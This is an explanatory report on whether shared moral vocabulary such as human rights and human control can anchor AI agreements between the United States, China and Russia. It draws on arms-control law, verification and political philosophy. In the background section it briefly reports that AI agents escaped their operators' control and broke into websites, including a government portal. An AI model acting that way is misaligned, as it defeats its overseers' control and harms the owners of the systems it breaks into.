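# Shared moral language as a basis for AI agreements between rival states

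## Background: the rivals, the forums and the argument

Governments competing over artificial intelligence (AI) often use the same moral words to describe what they want from it. In November 2026 China's embassy in Washington urged both countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Two months earlier, at a United Nations (UN) meeting on weapons law, Russia's delegate called human control an important part of complying with the laws of war, and the American delegate welcomed progress on "control and human judgment". Both speeches appear in the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

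A moral vocabulary is the set of words states use to say what is right, what is wrong or what they owe to people. It includes "human rights", "dignity", "humanity" and "conscience". It is an open question whether such words can make rival states keep an agreement on AI, or only make one easier to announce.

### The rivals and what they compete for

Rival states compete for military or technological advantage and do not trust each other's promises. The main rivals in AI are the United States, China and Russia.

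The United States and China compete mostly over AI models and chips. Reuters reports that both governments regard better models as strategically important for military and technological leadership. Training those models takes advanced processors that American companies design, and Washington restricts their sale. In late 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could get under an export license, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the Commerce Department had just added limits on renting such chips through data centers abroad.

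Much of AI's military appeal is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told the broadcaster VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than an adversary (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*; "SI", for superintelligence, is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Human control reduces that speed, since a person who must approve a strike needs time to do it.

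On the civilian side, the United States and China are rivals that face common dangers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, help with bioweapons, mass surveillance, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. Agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped in this way in 2026 and broke into several websites, including an Australian government portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if such an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, and how either government could then convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

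Russia matters more as a military power with a say in any weapons treaty than as a builder of leading models. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions on them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the diplomacy on military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Once someone activates it, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose an army owns three drones. A pilot steers the first and picks its targets. Software in the second highlights vehicles that look like tanks, and the pilot decides whether to fire. The third flies to an area its operator has chosen, searches for anything that matches a stored description of a tank, and strikes what it finds. Only the third is an autonomous weapon. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page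 by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), makes the same distinction between AI that assists an operator and a system that acts on what it detects.

Autonomous weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The United States said in a UN submission that its military wrote its own definition of them to cover weapons like Aegis and Phalanx, which defend against incoming missiles and have been in service for decades. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

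SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, listed definitions among the issues that still divided states after more than a decade of talks on lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group adopted a definition by consensus. It covers any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target, and so causing loss of life, without a human operator stepping in.

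That wording leaves much open to interpretation, as Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that only supports a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. "Operating together" is looser. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may fire, the parts that make up "the weapon" can change from one strike to the next. The word "capable" broadens the definition further, because a sensor might count as part of a weapon based on what it could contribute rather than what it does. The September wording also puts loss of life into the definition itself, whereas the expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered a system even if an army used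 it only to destroy objects.

### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. If a commander sends autonomous drones against an ammunition depot at the edge of a town, IHL permits the attack, including killing the soldiers on guard, on three conditions. The commander must direct the attack at the depot and not at the town (distinction). The expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). The commander must also take feasible steps to reduce that harm, such as waiting until the streets are empty (precautions in attack). These duties fall on people and states, and the GGE on LAWS draft states explicitly that machines do not bear them.

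International human rights law concerns what states owe to people under their power, in peace as well as in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *What is the difference between IHL and human rights law?* describes it as rules that individuals and groups can rely on to claim rights from their own states. Suppose a government runs face recognition on street cameras in peacetime to identify everyone who attended a protest. International humanitarian law (IHL) does not apply, because it covers only armed conflict, but human rights law does, through the rights to privacy and peaceful assembly.

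In wartime, human rights law and international humanitarian law (IHL) overlap. The ICRC explains that a government may suspend some human rights in an emergency, though never a "hard core" that includes the right to life, and that IHL allows no suspension apart from one narrow exception in the Fourth Geneva Convention.

The choice between the two matters for AI agreements because rules that rest on IHL alone do not cover a police force or a border guard in peacetime. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability under both bodies of law. Yet the September text refers only to IHL, while earlier versions covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames this change on late demands from several states,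 including Russia and the United States.

### Treaties, declarations and understandings

States can commit themselves in three main ways, the strongest of which is a binding treaty. American officials apply a test from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend to be legally bound, and the language must normally be precise enough to show whether they have kept their commitments. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague to pass. Vague language can still be binding, though. In Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, members pledge in very general terms to promote respect for human rights, among other goals, and these pledges are binding because the states that wrote them intended them to be.

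A non-binding declaration has, in the words of the same regulations, "political or moral weight" but no legal force. Their example is the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed in 1975. Lawyers tell binding and non-binding texts apart by small differences in wording. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission that it keeps "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, and that it will not call a non-binding text an "agreement". The everyday sense of "agreement" includes non-binding texts, so it is more useful for AI, where binding texts are scarce. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

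Governments like declarations because they are quick and flexible; an American president needs no vote in Congress to join one. It is unclear whether declarations change what governments do, though the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* acknowledges that they can carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Declarations are not legally binding, so if moral language has any force of its own, it should show in whether governments comply with them.

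A leaders' understanding is even looser, with two heads of government telling each other that they share a position, sometimes without a joint text. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it, VOA reports. Under the American regulations, even a spoken arrangement can be legally binding if the parties intend it to be and the terms are specific enough. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement between Trump and Xi would work or who would monitor it.

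### Why software is hard to verify

Monitoring, or verification, is the main practical difficulty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers who try to interpret the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

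A rule on autonomy is especially awkward because the second and third drones could be the same aircraft with different settings. An inspector who found the human approval step switched on would learn little about whether it would still be on the following week, because the owner could switch it off in minutes and copy the change to a thousand other drones.

Limits on the development of large AI models are more promising, because training them takes great numbers of physical chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many such agreements, given political will and some cooperation from the inspected country. The paper also lists what could defeat verification: better algorithms that need fewer chips, training spread over many sites, and the difficulty of telling what a chip is computing when its owner wants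 to hide it. These checks would not show whether a soldier had approved a particular strike. States may also leave a right to inspect unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but as of 2021 no member had done so, according to a source that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites.

### The forums

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Its expert group wrote the September definition. In November 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference extended the group's work to 2028 without settling whether the result will be binding.

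Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. They bring governments together with companies and researchers, cover military AI well beyond autonomous weapons, and produce non-binding documents. A separate American text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, had the endorsement of 55 states, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025).

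The general AI summits, which Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023, deal mainly with civilian AI. They too produce declarations rather than treaties. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

The United States and China also talk directly, without Russia. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI remains "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

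### The argument in four premises

An agreement has an anchor if something besides present advantage holds the parties to it. The argument that moral language can be such an anchor runs as follows.

1. Rival governments accept some of the same moral terms.
2. They apply those terms alike to enough cases.
3. Having accepted the terms changes what they do when interest pulls the other way.
4. AI resembles the weapons for which this has happened.

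Therefore shared moral language can anchor AI agreements between rivals.

For Premise 1, a government accepts a term when it uses the term in its own name and lets others quote it back, whether or not it is sincere. Evidence would count against the premise if it showed that one of the three governments refused a term outright, or used it in speeches and then bargained to keep it out of any text with consequences. The September negotiators removed a reference to "ethical considerations", which is the kind of evidence to look for.

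The argument needs premise 2 because two governments can use the same word and agree on little else. Suppose an officer approves every strike that a computer recommends, each within a second or two. If one government counts this as human control and another does not, their shared demand for human control does not settle the case. A few such disputes would do little damage, since every legal term has borderline cases. But the premise fails if the disputes extend to the central cases, the ones that made states want the agreement.

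The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is hard to test. The evidence has to come from cases in which a government had something to gain by breaking its word, because a state that keeps a rule it has no reason to break provides no evidence either way. The premise would be weaker if governments in that position usually broke their word and suffered no consequences. It would also be weaker if they kept their word but their records showed that they feared retaliation or thought the weapon of little use, because self-interest alone would then explain their restraint.

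The evidence for premise 3 comes from older weapons, above all chemical and nuclear ones, so the argument needs premise 4 to apply it to AI. A difference between those weapons and AI weakens the comparison only if it affects whatever made the earlier restraint work. For example, a doctor can recognize the injuries poison gas leaves, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved its last strike. If states refrained from using gas because outsiders could recognize a violation, a similar moral revulsion against autonomous weapons would not be enough to produce the same restraint.

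## What it means to share a moral vocabulary

Two governments that use the same moral word may or may not also share a definition of it, verdicts on particular cases, and the reasons behind those verdicts. Premise 1 of the argument is about shared words and premise 2 is about shared verdicts, so evidence for premise 1 may be only weak evidence for premise 2.

### Words, definitions, verdicts and reasons

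Two imaginary rival states, Avaria and Belmark, both announce that machines must never decide to kill a person. So far they share only the wording, because Avaria's generals think the rule forbids any weapon that picks its own human targets, while Belmark's think a weapon complies as long as an officer switched it on.

Suppose their diplomats then agree to define a machine as deciding to kill if it fires at a person whom no human approved as a target. That rules out Belmark's reading. A month later, a Belmark officer looks at a computer-generated list of forty people for ten seconds and approves it. Avaria says the machine decided, since nobody can assess forty people in ten seconds, while Belmark says the officer did. The two states share a definition but reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what counts as approving a target.

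After enough of these disputes, Avaria and Belmark might agree on every case, but their reasons could still differ. Avaria supports the ban out of respect for persons, because it thinks someone who understands what a life is worth should answer for each death. Belmark supports it because software makes mistakes.

States need not reach these levels in order. A government that never speaks of rights may condemn the same killings as one that often does. And if Aurel Sari is right about how much the UN expert group's definition of autonomous weapons leaves open, it gives states a common text without leading them to the same verdicts.

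Now suppose Belmark gains a large lead in military AI. Whether the ban lasts depends on what kind of agreement it was, and several philosophers have tried to describe the different kinds.

### Maritain: agreement without asking why

In 1947, while another UN body was drafting what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, surveyed thinkers and institutions around the world on the philosophical basis of human rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote the introduction to a selection of the replies that UNESCO published in 1949. *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (Taylor, 1996) quotes a passage in which Maritain is certain that only his own justification of human rights is sound, but can still agree on the practical convictions with people who are just as certain of an opposed justification.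 Asked how such divided people had agreed on a list of rights, Maritain made his best-known remark, that they could agree "provided no one asks us why" (in the philosopher V. Bradley Lewis's version).

Maritain argued that people of different faiths and philosophies can reach the same practical conclusion, such as that the police must not torture prisoners, for different reasons. Each person's reasons are part of a whole faith or philosophy, which nobody gives up in a committee meeting. He thought it mattered a great deal whose reasons were right, but that nobody could make others accept his own as a condition of working together.

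The survey is weak evidence for this. According to the anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), UNESCO sent out 150 to 170 copies and got about 60 replies. Most members of the commission drafting the Declaration had apparently never heard of the project, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the project's report. Some people UNESCO approached refused on principle to take part, and the volume's essay on the Soviet conception of rights was a paid commission. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale considers it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal, though later scholars used it as evidence that they are.

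The most serious objection to Maritain came in a reply from the British critic Herbert Read, who doubted that words like "rights" and "freedoms" could pass from one country to another without misunderstanding. If a word takes its meaning from the doctrine behind it, people with opposed doctrines who agree on a sentence have agreed on nothing practical. A list of rights signed by both Avaria and Belmark cannot show whether Read was right about them. Only cases can, such as whether they condemn the same strikes. If they do, their different doctrines have not given them different rules, but if they condemn different strikes, Read was right.

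Maritain's formula also depends on nobody having a reason to ask why. But because Belmark is ahead, its generals will want to know what the ban is for.

### Taylor: separating the rule from the right

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up Maritain's idea for a workshop in Bangkok. He hoped for an unforced consensus in which countries and civilizations with incompatible views of human nature would agree on norms of conduct, each for its own reasons, and be content to leave those views unreconciled. He thought this was possible, but he saw the Western history of the language of rights as an obstacle that Maritain's formula does not address.

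"It is wrong to kill me" states a rule that applies to everyone, while "I have a right to life" makes the protection something like my property. I can in principle waive it, and I have a part in enforcing it. Taylor calls this way of framing the protection a legal form, and distinguishes it from the philosophy that grew up with it in Europe, which puts individuals and their consent before society. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, saw the two together as a threat to community. Taylor proposes separating them so that a country could adopt either without the other, though he suspects both would need some changes.

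Replacing "rights" with "dignity" does not avoid the problem. Taylor cites the Japanese jurist Yasuaki Onuma, who objected that "dignity" comes from the same Western tradition and preferred to speak of spiritual and material well-being. Taylor suspected that Onuma's alternative was too vague. He also thought people might never find the right universal word, and that this would not matter, because the parties to a consensus need to agree only on norms of conduct and can each keep their own deeper values.

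The distinction between a rule and a right is useful to Avaria and Belmark. "Everyone has a right not to die by a machine's decision" goes further than the rule "No machine may decide to kill" because it could give a victim's family grounds to sue. Belmark, which worries about accidents, can accept the rule, refuse the right, and still sign an agreement with Avaria.

But the philosophy behind rights gave them much of their force. By Taylor's own account, rights came to override ordinary legislation partly because people believed that human beings have them simply because they are human. A state that adopts the rule without such a belief may find it easy to drop when following it becomes burdensome.

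### Rawls: what happens when one side pulls ahead

The American philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguished durable agreements from fragile ones. He called an agreement an overlapping consensus if each party endorses it on its own moral grounds. His typical example of the alternative, a modus vivendi, was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators write such a treaty so that neither side gains by breaking it. Each state then keeps it out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honoring treaties, but is ready to break it if conditions change.

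His historical case is religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other. The test is therefore whether a party would keep the rule if it became the stronger one.

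Belmark has just become the stronger one. What it does next depends on what "fear of accidents" meant:

- Belmark may have talked about accidents but signed because it could not win a race against Avaria. It can win now, so the ban ends. This is a modus vivendi.
- It may have feared that a malfunction would start a war. Avaria is weaker than before but can still retaliate, so the fear remains and the ban may survive on self-interest alone.
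- It may have worried about the civilians whom faulty machines would kill. That is a moral reason, so the ban could be part of an overlapping consensus. But suppose Belmark's lead comes from better software, and its machines now make fewer mistakes than its soldiers. The same concern for civilians then counts in favor of using them.

The last case is awkward for Rawls's test, which covers only changes in power. A sincere moral reason can depend on a fact about technology, in which case it lapses when the technology improves, and self-interest can outlast it. Avaria's reason is more durable in this respect, because greater accuracy does not address the objection that nobody chose the death. But Avaria has not been tempted to leave the agreement. If Avaria had gained the lead, respect for persons would have been its reason to stay, and that reason would have had to outweigh every military advantage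 of leaving.

It is doubtful that rival states can have an overlapping consensus. Rawls wrote about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share institutions and a tradition of democratic thought, and he left relations between states for later. In *The Law of Peoples*, he admitted only liberal and "decent" peoples to the scheme because, he argued, states as such follow their interests and lack a moral nature. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019) argues in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy* that even this group might not be stable, because the scheme does little about inequality, which can turn it into a modus vivendi. McKittrick-Sweitzer imagines a country, Haplessburg, that joins such an arrangement to get natural resources, grows weaker within it and ends up unable to leave. A weak member's compliance therefore does not show what its moral convictions are.

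Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into something better. Toleration began as a reluctant alternative to endless civil war. People then saw that it worked, came to trust others who were evidently doing their part, and slowly adjusted their wider beliefs to fit. This took generations, and it required each side to see the other complying. Rivals in military AI have little time and, because software is hard to verify, little ability to see whether the other side is complying.

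Rawls also held that agreement on principles is worthless unless the parties agree on how to assess evidence and apply the principles. In the case of the officer and his list, Avaria and Belmark would need to accept the same records of who approved what and agree on what those records prove.

### Sunstein: settling cases and leaving theory alone

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about justice still have to decide cases, often quickly, and do so by agreeing on the result and a narrow explanation for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) called these incompletely theorized agreements. People support laws protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope for new medicines, and they don't have to agree on the reason. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree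 on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve and had no evidence for fine-tuning sentences to deter crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had passed before.

In some incompletely theorized agreements, people accept a principle but disagree about particular cases. People who agree that murder is wrong, for example, disagree about abortion. Constitutions often begin as agreements of this kind. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes. He observed that when lawyers disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He contrasted this focus with that of Rawls, who was more concerned with people who differ over particulars but can agree on abstractions.

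A diplomat who followed this advice would list specific cases instead of debating dignity. Avaria and Belmark might agree that a machine may shoot down an incoming missile but may not hunt a named person, without discussing their philosophies. Sunstein counts it as an advantage that the losing side in such a settlement loses only that decision and can still argue from its larger convictions later.

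If the treaty said its purpose was to prevent accidents, Belmark could argue, once it pulled ahead, that its safer machines had achieved that purpose and made the ban obsolete. Leaving the purpose out prevents that argument, but it also means the two states have no shared reason to help them decide whether the ban covers a new weapon that is not on the list.

Sunstein conceded that people can converge on a result that is unjust or wrong. But the bigger difficulty for rival states is that the agreements he describes rely on institutions to settle the details. When American legislators cannot agree on details, they require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to work out what that means. A court has to reach a decision, and precedent limits its choices. Avaria and Belmark have no court or agency above them, so each would interpret the vague terms in its own favor.

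### Walzer: thin words and thick ones

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, wrote in *Thick and Thin* (1994) that moral terms have "minimal and maximal meanings" (quoted in Rector, *Will We March with the World's Children*). His example was a 1989 march in Prague, where demonstrators carried signs with words such as "Justice". Walzer, watching from abroad, knew that they wanted, among other things, "an end to arbitrary arrests" (quoted in *The Dangers of Walzer*). He could support them without knowing how they would divide up wealth or pay for hospitals. Those questions belong to the thick morality of a particular society, with its own history.

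Walzer held that people learn a thick morality first, and that thin morality consists of features that recur across many thick ones rather than being the foundation on which each culture builds. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* lists objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor as such features. Kelly (2018), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, reads Walzer's minimum standards of international justice as an overlap between local conceptions, which brings Walzer close to Rawls.

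The political theorist Peri Roberts objects that a thin universalism depends on ideas about society and the person. To call an act brutal, one must have some idea of what a person is and what others owe him. If that is right, this minimal morality is less neutral than it looks, and a state with a different idea of the person could dispute it.

Even if Walzer is right, the moral minimum would do little to sustain the ban. If autonomous drones burned a village with no soldiers in it, Avaria and Belmark would both call it an atrocity, both before and after Belmark gained its lead, because that judgment never depended on their reasons for the ban. But they could still disagree about whether a machine may fire at the crew of a tank, and tanks are what Belmark's generals care about. Agreement on the minimum is likely to survive a shift in power mainly because it forbids things that few armies need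 to do.

### How far people's moral judgments agree

Ethnographic records give some idea of how much moral views overlap across societies. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgments on seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could win admiration as a show of dominance.

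That is strong evidence that people everywhere approve of some of the same things. It is weaker evidence of how they rank those things when two conflict. It also gives rivals only limited reassurance, because the list includes bravery and loyalty to one's group, which soldiers show when they fight another group.

For the Moral Machine experiment, Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2018) released an online game in which a driverless car is about to crash and the player decides whom it spares. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Across the world, the strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

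The strength of these preferences varied across the 130 countries compared, which the researchers grouped into three clusters named Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan and several mostly Muslim countries, than in the Southern one, which was largely Latin American. The players were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so they do not represent their countries. They also had no way to answer that a machine should not make the choice at all, which is Avaria's position.

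Together, the studies suggest that people agree widely on what counts for or against an action, but less on how much each consideration matters. Governments deciding whether to ban autonomous weapons would have to weigh such considerations, for example fewer casualties among their own soldiers against the wrong of a death that no person chose. Neither study examined how governments do this.

### Cooperation on AI with little shared philosophy

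In 2020 researchers from Cambridge and Beijing applied the idea of agreement without shared foundations to AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Liu and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that misunderstandings undermine trust between cultures more than people suppose, and fundamental disagreements less. Gabbott sets out their case in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Chinese and Western cultures share some values, and their AI guidelines have themes in common, such as dignity, privacy and explainability. Much of the remaining mistrust comes from poor knowledge of each other, since Chinese scholars often read English but few Western scholars read Chinese. Academics can keep talking when governments do not, as American and Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

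In an English translation of China's 2017 national AI plan, for example, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had announced it would dominate the industry. The former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying later wrote that the plan meant China would be one global center among others.

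Better translation can correct a misreading of that sort, but it can do little about a conflict of interest that both sides understand. Shared themes in guidelines show agreement on words, while cooperation requires agreement on how those words apply to particular cases. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, yet, as Gabbott notes, China has used AI surveillance against minorities. The paper's more promising claim is that states can agree on specific statements while disagreeing on abstract principles, which is close to Sunstein's view.

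In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed incompletely theorized agreements between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, so that both groups could back the same policies. Those groups mistrust each other much less than the American and Chinese militaries do. Among states, the closest test of this approach so far is the UN expert group's definition, which the United States, China and Russia all chose not to block, though it is only a technical description of a weapon.

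## Human rights as the common language

Human rights have the best claim to universality of any moral vocabulary that rival states might share. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties. Courts and UN committees have spent decades working out what those treaties require, so a negotiator who proposes to protect "privacy" does not have to define it from scratch. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) argues more modestly that human rights cover some especially important and widely supported claims in AI ethics, though not the whole field, and that each society can build more specific values on top of them.

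### How the Universal Declaration was written

Critics often describe human rights as a Western export, and defenders usually reply by pointing to the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission responsible for the declaration, with the Chinese diplomat and philosopher P. C. Chang as vice-chair and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik as rapporteur.

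Chang wanted a text that people of any tradition could accept, and he helped keep God and nature out of Article 1 as the source of rights. The draft mentioned only reason, and he asked the drafters to add the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly the awareness that other people are human like oneself. They translated it as "conscience", which loses much of the meaning. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, objected to the phrase "all men", and the article now begins "All human beings". Latin American delegates, notably Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile, pressed for rights to work, education and a decent standard of living.

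The Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and seven other states abstained. The UN then had only 58 members, and European empires still ruled most of Africa. Chang spoke for the Nationalist government, which lost mainland China to the Communists a year later. Beijing does not treat all of that government's acts as its own. In 1998 its ambassador to the UN, Qin Huasun, called a Nationalist signature on a later human rights treaty "illegal and null and void", according to a news report archived on ibiblio.

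People from outside the West also helped write the Declaration, but that does not show that today's governments accept what it means. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that in the 1940s the idea of human rights was popular before anyone had agreed on its content, much as "AI ethics" is now. Drafting the Declaration gave the idea its content, which is encouraging for AI, but turning the Declaration into binding law took until 1966, and by then the drafters had divided the rights between two treaties.

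### Which covenants each rival has ratified

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, speech, assembly, religion, privacy and fair trials. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and living standards. A state that signs a covenant shows that it means to join, but only ratification binds it to the whole text.

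| | Civil and political rights | Economic, social and cultural rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
| Russia | Ratified 1973, as the Soviet Union | Ratified 1973, as the Soviet Union |

The University of Minnesota's *Ratification of International Human Rights Treaties* lists the American dates, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists the dates for the economic covenant under *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*.

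The United States and China have opposite priorities on human rights, and their officials' statements reflect this. When Qin signed the civil covenant for China in 1998, he described individual rights as resting on the rights to exist and to develop, according to ibiblio's report. CSIS's *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?* recounts how the United States helped write economic rights into the Universal Declaration but has hedged its support for them ever since. In 1986, the United States cast the only vote against the UN's Declaration on the Right to Development.

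Russia's record is a reason not to read too much into this. The Soviet Union ratified both covenants in the same year, while it was imprisoning dissidents. The other two governments limited what they ratified. The United States reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed as minors (its Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005) and declared that nobody could rely on the civil covenant's main articles directly in American courts. China attached a statement that it would apply the right to form trade unions in line with its own laws.

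Ratification is better evidence of which questions a government has agreed to answer, because parties to a treaty must report to a UN committee that can cite the treaty's text in reply. By that measure, premise 1 holds for only parts of the vocabulary. China has not agreed to answer to a committee about free speech, and the United States has not agreed to do so about health care.

### What Chinese documents mean by human rights

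Chinese officials often use the phrase "human rights". The State Council Information Office's *National Human Rights Action Plan of China (2026-2030)* (2026) opens with economic, social and cultural rights, the first of which is an adequate standard of living. According to Indonesia's news agency ANTARA (2026), the plan's formula for the rest of the world is to protect human rights through security, promote them through development and advance them through cooperation. Another part of the plan covers "emerging human rights", which include a better digital life, according to Xinhua's *Report outlines China's plan for guiding healthy development of emerging human rights* (2026). In this usage, a government advances human rights by bringing AI diagnosis to a remote village, even if the villagers cannot refuse to share their medical data.

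Putting subsistence and development first is a serious position. Free speech is of limited use to someone who is starving, and the UN has recognized a right to development since 1986. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) treats it as part of the human rights debate about AI, not as a peculiarly Chinese concern. But this order of priority has no stated end. When Qin signed the covenant in 1998, he said China had "basically solved" the problem of feeding and clothing its people, yet 28 years later China has still not ratified the covenant.

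China's proposals on AI contain the same ideas. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, calls for "people-centered" AI. It asks countries that supply AI abroad to respect the buyer's sovereignty, and says development should follow the "common values of humanity", which it lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 repeats the principle of sovereignty, offers developing countries help with building AI, and assigns global rules to the UN. A further plan in July 2026 covers practical matters such as data, computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

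Human rights law gives rights to individuals, usually against their own governments, but China's AI diplomacy often claims rights for countries against other countries. The Chinese foreign ministry's 2024 Shanghai Declaration refers to the "right of all countries to independent development", which Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* reads as a criticism of the United States, whose export controls restrict China's access to chips. Chinese and American diplomats could therefore both demand respect for rights in AI when the Chinese diplomat means access to chips and the American means the treatment of prisoners.

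Yet the rival states' moral vocabularies overlap, and the overlap has grown. Two sets of Chinese AI principles from 2019 used Confucian terms such as "harmony". The technology ethicist Emmie Hine notes in *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push* that the norms replacing them in 2021 refer to "human well-being" and resemble the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, Xiao (2026), a law professor in Beijing, finds that Chinese and American lawmakers both worry about personal data, discriminatory algorithms and children. Xiao writes that AI should not undermine "human dignity, rights or safety", and also asks each country to respect the other's "sovereignty and development path".

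### From "democratic values" to American dominance

American officials have changed their language more than Chinese ones have. Under President Biden the key phrase was "democratic values". In a 2023 text, the United States and the European Union said that trustworthy AI should rest on shared democratic values, including the rule of law and fundamental rights, and the G7 group of rich democracies used similar words. Hine thinks this language made cooperation with China very hard, because it implied that Washington would not work with an authoritarian government even if it stopped its abuses. The phrase "human rights" leaves more room for agreement, because a one-party state can promise to stop torturing prisoners without changing its political system.

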